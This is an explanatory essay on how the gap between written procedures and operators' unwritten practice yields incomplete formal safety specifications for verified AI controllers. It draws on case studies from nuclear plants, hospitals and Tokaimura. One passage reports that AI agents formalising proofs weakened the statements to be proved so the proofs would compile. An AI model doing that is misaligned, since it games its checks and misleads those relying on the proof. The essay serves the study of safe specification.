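# Written procedures, operators' actual practice and flawed formal safety specifications

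## Operating procedures, operators' knowledge and formal specifications

An operating procedure is a set of written instructions for running a plant or system, such as how to start a pump, in what order to open the valves, and what to do when an alarm sounds. Power stations, electricity grids, waterworks and the cooling systems of data centres all depend on these procedures, and also on operators' knowledge that isn't written in them. Safety researchers have studied this difference for decades. It now also matters because engineers are trying to hand part of the running to AI systems and to prove mathematically that those systems will act safely. Such a proof needs an exact statement of what counts as safe. Manuals and interviews with staff are the obvious sources for that statement, but it will lack any rule that operators follow and have never written down or mentioned, and the proof can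 succeed even though the rule is missing.

### What operators do and what they know

Control room operators monitor and control a process through instruments, usually at some distance from the machinery. *Power Plant Operators*, a page on the American careers site My Next Move, lists adjusting controls to generate a specified amount of power, checking indicators for signs of operating problems, and matching a generator's output to the phase, frequency or voltage of the supply. The duties in O*NET OnLine's *Nuclear Power Reactor Operators* include moving control rods (which regulate the chain reaction), recording data in logs and carrying out emergency procedures. Nuclear operators may also have to respond to abnormalities, find their causes and recommend remedies. Written procedures help with all these tasks, but diagnosing an unfamiliar fault takes far more judgement than a routine start-up.

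A written procedure usually has several uses. It instructs the operator at the panel, trains newcomers, and records what the company told its staff to do, which a regulator or a court can later compare with what happened. These uses conflict, because a trainee benefits from background that an operator has no time to read while an alarm is sounding, and a company lawyer may prefer a flat prohibition to a permission with five conditions. Anyone who turns a sentence from a manual into a formal rule therefore has to ask why the sentence is there.

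Much of what operators know is tacit, meaning that they use it in their work but have not put it into words and may be unable to. For example, a cook may know from the sound of the oil when to add the onions but be unable to state its temperature. A workaround is an action outside the written procedure that people take to get past an obstacle or defect. If an office printer jams whenever its tray is full, the staff learn to fill the tray halfway, whatever the instructions recommend. Any of them could explain this if asked, but after a year few would think to mention it. Steven Shorrock, a psychologist who works on safety in European air traffic management, writes in *The archetypes of human work* (2017) that adjustments and workarounds are hard to prescribe and hard to identify, and that insiders can come to find them unremarkable.

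### Imagined, prescribed, disclosed and done

Safety researchers usually discuss the gap between written procedures and actual practice in terms of work-as-imagined and work-as-done. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work-as-imagined as people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how work should be done. Work-as-done is how people actually do it, in a particular case or routinely. Hollnagel traced the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s.

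Everyone imagines work, including the people who do it. An operator may start a shift with a plan, find by mid-morning that it will not work, and change it. Hollnagel called this the egocentric case and thought it mostly harmless, because the plan and the work are close together in space and time. Problems arise in the "allocentric" case, where people imagine the work of others. People who write plans and procedures are typically away from the workplace and lack current knowledge of everyday activity there, so they get little feedback when they are wrong. In discussions of procedures, work-as-imagined normally means only what those who write procedures for, manage or regulate the work believe about it.

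Better drafting would narrow the gap between procedures and practice, but Hollnagel argued that it cannot close it. An instruction assumes certain working conditions, a "World-as-Imagined", and those conditions are rarely stable. Chip and pharmaceutical manufacturers control theirs almost fully, at considerable cost. Most other industries cannot, and perhaps should not try. Hollnagel therefore rejected two simple remedies, forcing practice to match the procedure and rewriting the procedure to match practice. He recommended studying what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits. Neither the procedure nor the practice is right by definition, since a workaround may keep a plant safe or may eventually cause an accident.

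*Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system* (Petersson, Määttä and colleagues, 2026) summarises two terms that Shorrock and Williams added later. Work-as-prescribed is the formal expectation set out in laws, procedures, checklists and job descriptions. Work-as-disclosed is what people say about work in interviews, surveys, meetings and documents. Prescribed work can differ from imagined work, since a manager may know that a manual is out of date. Disclosed work can differ from practice because the speaker may not know the work well, may struggle to convey technical detail, or may fear the consequences (Shorrock, 2020, *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*).

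Petersson and colleagues used the four terms to sort evidence about a Swedish national health body from five policy documents, interviews with nine people and two meetings they observed. The documents mainly provided examples of work-as-imagined, and the interviews mainly work-as-disclosed. Only the meetings provided examples of work-as-done, and there were few of them. Committees on patient involvement are very different from a control room, but an engineer with a manual and interview transcripts is in a similar position, because those sources cover prescribed and disclosed work and may contain no direct evidence of work-as-done.

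### What a proof covers

A formal specification defines mathematically which behaviours of a system are allowed. A "behaviour" here is the whole sequence of the system's states and actions over time. Engineers often write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever A happens, B follows within five minutes". The system may be an AI controller, meaning a learned or language-model-based system that chooses actions in a physical or operational process.

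*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme for proving properties of an AI system. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; for a controller in a power station, this is a model of the plant. The verifier produces a certificate, in the strongest case a formal proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The verifier takes the specification and the model as given, so its proof is no evidence that either is right.

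Suppose a plant has two pumps, A and B, that circulate cooling water. The specification has two rules, both from the manual: the water must stay below 35 °C, and the pumps must never run together. Operators also follow an unwritten rule. After stopping pump B, they leave it off for twenty minutes because its motor overheats if it is restarted warm. An AI controller that alternates the pumps every five minutes keeps the water cool and never runs both pumps at once, so it can be proved to meet the specification even though it ruins pump B.

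The omission could have happened in the specification, which has no rule about resting the pump, or in the plant model, which does not represent the motor heating up. Without that heating in the model, even a general rule such as "no motor may overheat" would have caught nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof covering *n* steps should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a minute for a day, *n* is 1,440, and an ε of one in ten thousand gives about 87 per cent. But this is only the probability of meeting the specification, and the controller that ruins pump B meets it. The scheme also permits several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, for cases where the people writing them are unsure. This helps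 with doubts that somebody already has, but it is less clear how it would help with a restriction that nobody has thought of.

Hollnagel's argument that nobody can fully prescribe work does not make good safety specifications impossible, because a specification only has to rule out what is unacceptable, not tell the controller how to run the plant. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such specifications are routine in automated controller design, where a typical requirement is that a machine stay within a safe region, and that they become harder to write as systems move into more open-ended settings. This objection is fair, and it may be decisive for a single pump with known limits. But a specification still depends on how its writers imagine the plant, and it can't deliberately protect pump B's rest periods unless someone knows the pump needs them.

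### Missing rules and excess rules

Comparing two sets of behaviours distinguishes two ways a specification can be wrong. Let *S* be the set of behaviours the specification allows, and *A* the set of behaviours that are actually acceptable.

A missing rule is a restriction that operators follow but the specification omits, so the specification allows something unsafe. Some behaviour, such as the five-minute restart of pump B, is then in *S* but not in *A*.

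An excess rule is a restriction in the specification that forbids something acceptable or necessary, so some behaviour lies in *A* but outside *S*. Suppose the manual's ban on running both pumps dates from when the plant had a weak electricity supply. The plant has since replaced that supply, and operators run both pumps on the hottest afternoons. A specification copied from the manual forbids this.

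The proof establishes that *C*, the set of behaviours the controller can produce, lies inside *S*. The plant's owner wants *C* to lie inside *A*. The proof guarantees this if *S* lies inside *A*, that is, if no rules are missing. If a rule is missing, the controller may still behave well, but the proof does not guarantee it.

Designers sometimes include excess rules on purpose, since these seem to be the safer error. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications, which are meant to be sufficient for safety without being necessary for it. Excess rules usually just reduce efficiency, but they become a safety problem when they forbid the only good action left. On the hottest afternoons, a single pump cannot keep the water below 35 °C, so no available action satisfies both rules. A verifier would expose the conflict only if the plant model included such afternoons.

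*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a software specification sound if it does not reject valid implementations and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. An excess rule therefore makes a specification unsound, and a missing rule makes it incomplete. In one of Lahiri's examples, a program should list the elements common to two collections. The language model GPT-4 wrote the specification, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every listed element to occur in both collections and forbade duplicates, but it did not require the program to list all the common elements. A program that always returns an empty list therefore passes. Automated tests found this gap, which the reviewers had missed.

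This task was only a few lines long, and its intent was fully visible. *A* is much harder to determine for a plant. Lahiri stressed that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness, and in a control room the relevant users are several shifts of operators, each with partial knowledge. Their habits are evidence about *A* but do not define it, since some of those habits are bad.

Errors of both kinds are common even in small, self-contained problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits specifications for 80 programming problems, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Of these specifications, 21 were based on a misreading of the problem description, 10 had constraints that were too tight or too loose, and 4 lacked a clause for an edge case such as an empty list.

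In the interview study *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), one software verification practitioner remarked that after a successful proof "you have to know that your specification is good". Interviewees mentioned reviewing specifications by hand, which they found error-prone, and checking them against test cases or existing documentation. Checking against documentation is weak protection for a plant, because if the specification came from the manual, comparing the two won't reveal anything that both leave out.

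### Why the specification now matters more

Until recently, proofs took so much work that these questions were fairly academic. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. Ammann contrasts this with a 2025 benchmark of more than twelve thousand specifications. Given a finished specification for each task, off-the-shelf AI models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, and for 44 and 27 per cent in two others.

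Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme aims to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, so that code, control systems and scientific models come with quantitative guarantees. In the programme's thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans need to audit carefully. The thesis also covers elicitation, which means getting knowledge from people or from traces of their work into a usable record. This includes helping stakeholders to articulate requirements when their knowledge is "tacit, partial, or held across multiple parties". The programme is also funding tools for reviewing specifications.

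Plants are no longer the first target of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI models had advanced faster than expected and that the toolkit would widen beyond the control of physical systems. ARIA dropped a planned second funding call for physical-system applications and turned to cybersecurity. Energy dispatch, industrial process control and water operations are still on the programme thesis's list of possible applications. In an earlier project, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Interviews yield work-as-disclosed, so such models depend heavily on what the interviewees thought to mention.

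AI may take over some of the specification work too. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them and generate cases in which two candidates differ. In the case studies of *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), agents were useful for local proof work but struggled to translate informal statements into formal ones, and they tended to weaken what had to be proved if that made the proof compile. The paper recommends that human experts own the specification, but in a plant, an expert in formal logic is seldom also an expert on pump B.

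The second expert's knowledge must pass from practice into a document, an interview, a formal rule and finally a controller. At the invented plant, operators rest pump B for twenty minutes before restarting it. The manual's author, who last worked a shift before the current motor was installed, leaves this out. When an interviewer asks how the crew changes over the pumps, the operator describes the steps in the manual, because the wait no longer feels like a step. The engineer formalises what the manual and the transcript contain, so the rules omit the wait. The controller then restarts the pump after five minutes, and the proof that it has broken no rule is valid.

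## Why operators depart from written procedures

At the invented plant, operators added a twenty-minute wait that wasn't in the manual, and the wait protected pump B. Other departures from written procedures save time, work around a broken part or correct a mistake in the manual. Some of these have killed people. An engineer who discovers that operators do something the manual doesn't mention needs to know why before deciding whether a formal specification should require, permit or forbid it.

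### How often workers depart from procedures

*The realities of procedure deviance* (Mendoza, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares what workers do with what administrators expect. The researchers interviewed 26 people who used procedures at a chemical plant in the southern United States, and 13 administrators at several of the same company's sites, including technical advisers, logistics leaders and safety technicians. On average, the workers estimated that they either did not use a procedure or did not follow it exactly 30.8 per cent of the time. The administrators' average estimate of how often workers did this was 19.8 per cent.

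Estimates ranged from 0 to 90 per cent in both groups, and with so few people, the 11-point difference between them may be due to chance. The figures also include workers who do every step correctly from memory without opening the document, so they overstate how often anyone did something the manual rules out. But people may understate their own departures in interviews.

Three administrators based their estimates on internal error reports, and those estimates averaged only 5 per cent. Error reports are a poor guide to ordinary practice because people write them when something has gone wrong, and nobody has a reason to report a departure that works.

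The two groups also explained the departures differently. Five administrators but no workers mentioned unintentional errors. Seven workers mentioned the influence of coworkers, which no administrator did. One worker said partners learn each other's routines and settle into a shared way of doing a job. Twelve workers said they departed more from procedures on frequent tasks, which they knew well enough to change, and five said they departed less when a task was hazardous. If these accounts are accurate, the manual may be closest to practice on the most dangerous tasks.

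### When the written procedure does not work

Researchers have documented workarounds in hospitals in unusual detail. Many hospitals use barcode systems for giving medicines. A nurse scans the medicine and then the patient's wristband, and a computer warns of a wrong patient, drug, dose or time. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these systems at five American hospitals. They watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings, took part in a formal analysis of possible failures, and examined a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. The logs covered about 308,000 doses and showed that nurses overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of medications and 4.2 per cent of patients.

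Some of these overrides happened because the procedure did not fit the case. A doctor may order 4 mg of morphine when the hospital stocks only 10 mg syringes. The computer reads the dose from the barcode as 10 mg, so a nurse who gives the correct 4 mg has to override an overdose alarm or correct the record afterwards. The logs contained 1,098 medication overrides for doses or formulations that differed from the order.

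Procedures can also conflict with each other. When a patient is in isolation, infection control requires nurses to keep equipment uncontaminated, but the barcode procedure requires them to bring the scanner to the bedside. A plastic cover protects the scanner but may stop it from reading the barcode. If it does, no available action satisfies both rules, as at the invented plant on the hottest afternoons. Koppel and colleagues grouped this conflict with other clashes between safety procedures and the flow of work. Nurses gave reasons from this group for 703 patient overrides and 259 medication overrides.

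Degraded equipment was another cause. After some of the batteries in the scanners and computer carts failed, staff started keeping the machines plugged in all the time, which made the batteries fail sooner. One hospital group eventually replaced the batteries in every machine. Dead batteries, broken scanners and similar faults accounted for 1,334 patient overrides and 575 medication overrides in the month of logs. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, still lists unusable barcodes, poor maintenance and a poor fit between the technology and clinical work.

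Operators sometimes depart from a procedure because the document itself is wrong. The chemical workers told Mendoza and colleagues that they had to depart from procedures that contained errors, and some departed from outdated ones to work more safely. Such errors can last for years, because companies in the industry often start revising a procedure only after a serious incident or a near miss. Workers could ask for an amendment, but many do not, so their corrections stay in their practice and never get into the manual. *Where Two Ends Meet* (Mendoza, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier comparison at a petrochemical producer, found that operators and other stakeholders disagreed about why operators don't use the amendment process.

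*The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, calls cases like these "situational violations", in which an obstacle makes it hard to comply. It contrasts them with routine violations, in which workers habitually cut corners to save time or effort, or to finish a job on schedule.

### When the written procedure is slower

Time and production pressure came up in both studies. Some of the chemical company's administrators blamed quotas, and one described workers as high performers who wanted to load as many pallets as they could, as fast as they could. In the hospitals, nurses on understaffed wards rushed or left out steps.

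People also take shortcuts when they aren't under pressure, because the written way is slower and nothing has gone wrong so far. One chemical worker who loaded rail cars finished everything at ground level before climbing to the top, although the procedure put the steps in a different order. This may well be harmless. Mendoza and colleagues point out that a writer with little experience of a task may think every step has to come in a set order, while the person doing it may know that some can be swapped. But the worker may only be assuming this, and a written order sometimes prevents a danger that the document doesn't explain.

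Some nurses took a more worrying shortcut. Instead of scanning a patient's wristband, they scanned spare copies of the barcode that staff had attached to doorjambs, clipboards or their own belts. The computer then confirmed that the medicine matched the copy, so an engineer who studied only the logs would see a correct scan even though nobody had checked who was in the bed.

The logs are also weak evidence about motives. The system makes nurses give a reason for each override, and few are likely to record that they were in a hurry. Nurses said the standard procedure was slower or more difficult for only 12 patient overrides and 35 medication overrides. For 24,620 medication overrides, they said the barcode would not scan, without specifying what was wrong. Koppel and colleagues cautioned that the override data can show that a cause exists but not how common it is.

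### Working to rule

A work-to-rule, in which employees protest by doing exactly what the rulebook requires and no more, can provide a rough test of whether written rules are enough to run an organisation. In 1972 the British train drivers' union ASLEF advised its members to "strictly observe" their employer's rules. This brought the entire rail network to a halt, according to *Getting to grips with work-to-rule action*, a page from Perkbox, a company that sells employee benefits.

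If strict compliance stops the trains, then the railway must normally depend on staff who depart from the rules or read them generously. A dispute is an imperfect test of this, though, because the staff want to cause delay and may choose the slowest reading of every rule. The dispute suggests that the rulebook forbade or slowed a good deal of acceptable work, but because a stationary train is usually safe, it provides almost no evidence about whether the rulebook failed to prohibit anything dangerous. A specification copied from such a rulebook might keep passengers safe but be useless for running trains.

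### Rules as limits and rules as resources

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from departures like these. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews the research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and describes two models. In the top-down model, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits that managers impose on operators, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In the bottom-up model, operators are experts who develop rules locally and keep changing them, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to varied real situations.

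If the top-down model is right, a specification copied from a good manual would be nearly correct, but if the bottom-up model is right, it would lack much of what makes the plant work. Hale and Borys drew on both models to propose a framework in which organisations continually monitor and adapt their rules.

There is decent evidence for the bottom-up model. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* (Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2018) found that community pharmacy staff broke procedures to protect patients as well as to save time, and that whether a violation was appropriate depended heavily on context.

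*Experimental Study on the Effect of a Procedure Under Unexpected Situations* (Takahashi, Karikawa and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when people depend on a procedure and then meet a situation it doesn't cover. Students at Tohoku University in Japan ran a simulated electricity grid. They had to balance wind power, solar power, a battery and a fuel cell against changing demand, keep the voltage near 67 kV, and shut down the power sources for daily inspections. Everyone received a basic manual about the equipment. One group of 20 also received a procedure manual, with a flowchart for restoring the voltage and a timetable for inspections. The experimenters told this group to follow it and warned anyone who did not. The other 20 relied on their own judgement.

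Both groups practised on normal days and on days with faults that the procedures could handle. The test then added four days with new faults that the procedures could not resolve. On those days, the procedure group had significantly more blackouts. It had fewer blackouts on the days with familiar faults, but that difference was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.081). The procedure group also felt more time pressure during the new faults. Takahashi and colleagues suggested that its members had used up time trying the procedure before improvising.

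The participants were students with a few hours of practice, not professional operators, and the experimenters chose the new faults so that the procedures would fail. The group without procedures had also made its own decisions during the practice runs, so its advantage may come from that experience rather than from any harm the procedures did. In an earlier study by Takahashi's group, people whose procedures explained the reasons for the steps coped better with unexpected situations than people whose procedures only listed the steps. This suggests that operators struggle with unexpected situations partly because their manuals don't explain the reasons for the steps.

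The same experiment provides some support for the top-down model. On normal days and on days with familiar faults, voltage control varied less from student to student in the procedure group. Their control was worse on average, because the procedure had them act only after the voltage crossed a threshold. But a plant manager may reasonably prefer a crew that performs predictably to one that includes a few very skilled improvisers.

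Mendoza and colleagues cite an international survey of operators in which departures from procedures correlated with incidents and near misses. The correlation does not prove that departures cause incidents, because poor procedures could cause both. *A mixed-methods strategy to analyse the dynamics of safety violations*, a study of construction in Hong Kong, reports that workers are more likely to break rules they consider poor. Mendoza and colleagues also cite the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people. Investigators linked it both to missing procedures and to a failure to follow existing ones.

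*Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined formal reports of events at nuclear plants in China between 2021 and 2025. Of 47 events in the less serious of two classes, 80.9 per cent involved a procedural problem, a category that includes defects in the procedures as well as operators' failures to follow them. Some of those failures were also unintentional. Confusing labels, layouts and status displays contributed to 42.6 per cent of the events, and nearly all of those also involved a procedural problem. Event reports leave out the shifts on which operators departed from a procedure without incident, so they cannot show how dangerous an average departure is.

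### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in a 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, how competent people can gradually move into danger. He pictured the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. Past one boundary the organisation goes bankrupt, past another the workload becomes unacceptable, and past the third there are accidents. Managers press for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work. Both pressures push work towards the third boundary, and people may not know where it is until they cross it. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but they have to continue for as long as the pressures do.

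Workers can use a dangerous shortcut for a long time without an accident. If a shortcut causes an accident once in every thousand uses and a crew uses it every day, the chance of a first year without an accident is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69 per cent. After such a year, the crew would probably regard the shortcut as well tested. Workers can also underestimate risks whose outcomes are known, as Iszatt-White (2007) describes in *Catching them at it*, an ethnographic study of road maintenance.

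The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual process by which a deviant practice becomes acceptable, because no harm seems to follow, the "normalisation of deviance". She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) recounts. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on 14 of the previous 24 missions. NASA classed the seals as parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill its crew, but repeatedly waived the resulting launch constraint because earlier flights had succeeded. One manager later said the risk of erosion had been "accepted and indeed expected". On the eve of the launch, the forecast was about −1 °C, and engineers warned that the seals might not work. They had too little test data below 12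 °C, and NASA's leadership did not consider this a good enough reason to delay.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam broke off a fuel tank and punctured a wing. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. Months before the accident, NASA had downgraded the problem from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item".

In both cases, the organisation recorded its growing tolerance in waivers and reclassifications. Documents can therefore drift along with practice, so agreement between the two does not show that either is safe.

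Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers that apply Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance to high-risk industries. Recurring themes included production pressure, organisational culture and a lack of bad consequences. Most of this literature is conceptual, so it explains well how an unsafe habit can become normal but does little to help estimate how many unwritten habits are unsafe.

### The Tokaimura accident

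At Tokaimura in Japan, workers departed from a procedure that had itself changed the approved process without authorisation. The company JCO was preparing a solution of enriched uranium for Joyo, an experimental reactor. If enough enriched uranium collects in one place, it can start a self-sustaining chain reaction, called a criticality, which releases intense radiation. The risk also depends on the container's shape, because neutrons escape more easily from a narrow vessel than from a wide one. The approved process used a series of vessels that prevented a criticality.

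This process was slow. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura*, JCO changed its procedures so that workers could mix the solution in ten-litre steel buckets. A production manager and a managing director approved the change, but the company did not submit it to the regulators because it knew they would refuse. Even the revised procedure required workers to empty the buckets into the dissolving tank and keep the uranium below 2.4 kg.

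On 30 September 1999, two workers poured seven buckets into a different vessel, the precipitation tank, which lacked the protective shape. According to a book review from CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group critical of nuclear power, the tank received 16.6 kg of uranium. A chain reaction began, and three workers received severe doses of radiation. One died that December and another the following April, according to the WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the uranium industry.

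*Human Factor Analysis of JCO Criticality Accident* identifies the workers' departure from the approved procedure as the direct cause of the accident, with several organisational causes behind it. Takagi argues, in a book reviewed by CNIC, that blaming the workers misses the point because shortcuts were accepted practice at JCO. In their review of the accident, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff agreed with the Japanese government that inadequate regulation was a root cause (NRC 2000).

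The Tokaimura accident is strong evidence against basing specifications on practice alone. An engineer who formalised what the workers did could have included the fatal step. JCO's internal manual was also unsafe, since it included the bucket method. But it also contained the 2.4 kg limit, and a controller that applied that limit could not have put 16.6 kg in the tank.

### Why nuclear plants record workarounds as defects

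In the power industry, "operator workaround" has a narrower meaning than "workaround" has in hospitals. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Operator Workaround Guideline* (2018) defines it as an action that operators take to compensate for equipment that is degraded or does not conform to its design. For example, operators may drain a tank by hand because the automatic drain has failed, or partly open a bypass valve because the automatic control valve no longer works properly.

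Nuclear plants log such workarounds as defects to be removed, even when operators carry them out perfectly. The main reason is that workarounds may add to operators' work in an emergency. Draining a tank once a shift is easy on a quiet night, but in an emergency the same operator has to remember the tank while dealing with alarms. Several workarounds that are each manageable may together be too much. EPRI quotes the US regulator's explanation that workarounds can make tasks more complex during an event and leave less time for them.

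In a guideline prepared with fossil-fuel and hydroelectric plants, EPRI gives similar reasons for tracking workarounds there. Every workaround adds risk by departing from the design and indicates that something has broken. If nobody tracks it, the abnormal condition can become "the new normal", which closely resembles Vaughan's account of NASA. A log helps prevent this by keeping the fault on a list of repairs even after the crew has become used to it.

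Such a log would be very useful to an engineer writing a specification, because it records an unwritten practice and the fault that made it necessary. At the invented plant, an entry for pump B might read "leave off for twenty minutes; motor overheats if restarted warm". The engineer could add the missing rule and would know to delete it once the plant replaced the motor, because the wait would then be an excess rule.

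But operators only log what they recognise as a workaround for faulty equipment. The worker who did the rail car steps in a different order had no fault to report, and JCO's workers were not using buckets to make up for a broken tank. The crew might not log pump B's wait either, if they no longer notice it.

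## What studies inside control rooms have found

An observer may notice a habit that the crew has stopped noticing, such as the wait before restarting pump B. Since the 1990s, researchers have sat in the control rooms of nuclear plants, electricity companies and ambulance services, recorded what operators did and asked them about it. Roth, O'Hara and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a guide prepared for the US nuclear regulator, that such visits can reveal informal practices that people would not mention if asked about their work elsewhere.

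Most of the unwritten knowledge in these studies is of six kinds. Operators know how to adapt alarms and displays, which rules they can set aside, which instruments and records to distrust, how much margin to leave, when to act or wait, and how to follow colleagues' work by talking and overhearing. Some of this knowledge is unreliable. Crews sometimes acted on mistaken beliefs, and at least one departure from procedure made a shift considerably harder.

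### Adapting alarms and displays

Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns found that a nuclear operator's job on an uneventful shift is closer to problem-solving than to watching steady instruments and reacting if one moves. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997) reports that they observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants for more than 200 hours. Both plants were in Canada. According to Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design*, one had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other was slightly more computerised.

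*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), a later account of the research, explains that the operators' main difficulty was picking out relevant changes from a noisy background, not spotting a faint sign of trouble among steady readings. Many readings changed without anything being wrong. At both plants, operators had done what Roth called "finishing the design" by developing their own ways to suppress meaningless changes, make important readings stand out and create information that the designers had not provided.

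*Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation* (Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal, 2006) reports that one way operators created information was to change set-points and alarm levels. Suppose, for example, that a tank takes an hour to fill and has an alarm at 90 per cent, designed to warn of overfilling. An operator who wants to stop at 60 per cent can use the alarm as a timer by lowering it to that level, doing other work, and closing the valve when it sounds.

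Temporarily moving the alarm from 90 per cent to 60 per cent frees the operator to attend to the rest of the plant, but it could cause trouble if the operator forgets to restore the alarm and the next crew relies on it. An engineer who took the 90 per cent level from the design documents would also misread the plant's records, mistaking a planned alarm at 60 per cent for a fault.

The researchers then observed 11 operators for about 88 hours at a third plant, which had more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* reports that these operators actively kept their workload within what they could handle. They also needed to know more about the interface itself than operators in the older rooms did. Operators with computer displays must narrow down many possible views to the one that fits the situation, whereas those with fixed instruments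 have to find ways to get more information from the instruments on the wall.

New technology therefore changed what operators had to know, but they still needed their own strategies. Much of this knowledge may not belong in a specification for an AI controller. A controller that reads the sensors directly doesn't need a trick that makes a dial easier to see, but it would still need data on any changes people had made to the alarm levels or set-points it relied on.

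### Knowing which rule to set aside

Carvalho's group observed five crews from a 1,350 MW nuclear plant on the Brazilian coast for 40 hours, including 16 hours in a training simulator. They chose busy periods, when the crews were shutting down, testing or starting up the reactor. Four analysts each followed one operator, three cameras filmed the room, and the operators carried recorders in their pockets. *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies* (Carvalho, Santos and Vidal, 2008) describes several of the same events, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

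The procedures were on paper and in English, which was not the operators' first language. The foreman read them aloud and the operators carried out each step. When something unexpected happened, the foreman stopped reading and walked over to the instruments. During one shutdown, the foreman visited the operators' workstations nearly 40 times in two hours.

One such problem involved the circuits that cool a reactor after shutdown, when its fuel still gives off heat. The procedure required the crew to switch off two of the four main coolant pumps. Pressure then rose from 33 to 36 bar, above a 34 bar limit, and an automatic device called an interlock blocked one of the three cooling circuits in use. The crew discussed whether to open a circuit breaker to defeat the interlock or lower the pressure by hand with a spray system. They used the spray, the circuit restarted, and the reactor reached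 its cold state about an hour later.

Carvalho and colleagues treat both remedies as ways around the automation, but opening the breaker would have removed a protection, while lowering the pressure brought the plant back within the limit that the protection enforced. A controller instructed only to restore cooling might do either.

The crew knew about the spray because a reactor operator arriving for the next shift had dealt with the same problem before. If the block had happened a few hours earlier, that operator would probably not have been in the building. Carvalho and colleagues found that crews did not necessarily share this sort of knowledge with the rest of the organisation. The knowledge passed between crews when they met, or came up when the problem recurred.

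Another crew was preparing to test the primary circuit, which carries water through the reactor, for leaks. The procedure required them to disconnect a pump electrically. The pump was already off and its outlet valve was locked shut. Disconnecting it would have meant repeating an eight-hour test that the plant had completed the day before. The foreman wondered aloud what the procedure's author had been worried about. After discussing it for about 20 minutes and checking the engineering diagrams, the crew left the pump connected. They had reasoned carefully, but they had to guess why the rule they were breaking existed. Different groups of specialists had prepared the operation manual, the test procedure and the work schedule at different times, and nobody had reconciled them.

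A similar guess went badly during the shutdown. Instrument tests were scheduled to start just after the reactor stopped at 23:30, but their procedure required a cold reactor, which would take at least six more hours. The supervisor asked a technician which conditions the tests really needed, got no clear answer and let them go ahead. Alarms sounded constantly, and the crew silenced the buzzer by reaching inside the alarm rack, which was a violation. The tests also sent false signals to the automatic system, which stopped important equipment, including part of the heat removal system. A reactor operator said they could not tell whether the tests or a real fault had caused the stoppages. The supervisor halted the tests at 02:00, tried again at 04:00 and gave up at 05:15.

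Carvalho and colleagues defend silencing the buzzer, since the reactor was already off and the noise was disrupting the work. That decision seems reasonable in itself. But the crew only had to silence the buzzer because the supervisor had set aside the requirement for a cold reactor, and that requirement may well have existed to prevent this kind of interference.

In the simulator, an emergency procedure required the crew to reduce the pressure in the primary circuit to 80 bar. The instructor stopped the exercise and told them to check a graph of pressure against temperature first, a condition missing from the written procedure. Water boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure, so reducing the pressure at the wrong moment could make the reactor's cooling water boil. The operators understood the danger at once, but answered that they would be in serious trouble if they did not follow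 the procedures.

This is an example of a missing rule. A specification that copied the emergency procedure would permit the drop to 80 bar at any temperature, which the instructor knew was unsafe. The crew's answer also suggests why such a condition can stay unwritten. Operators who add it on their own initiative lose the defence of having followed the text and are responsible if something goes wrong.

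### Distrusting instruments and records

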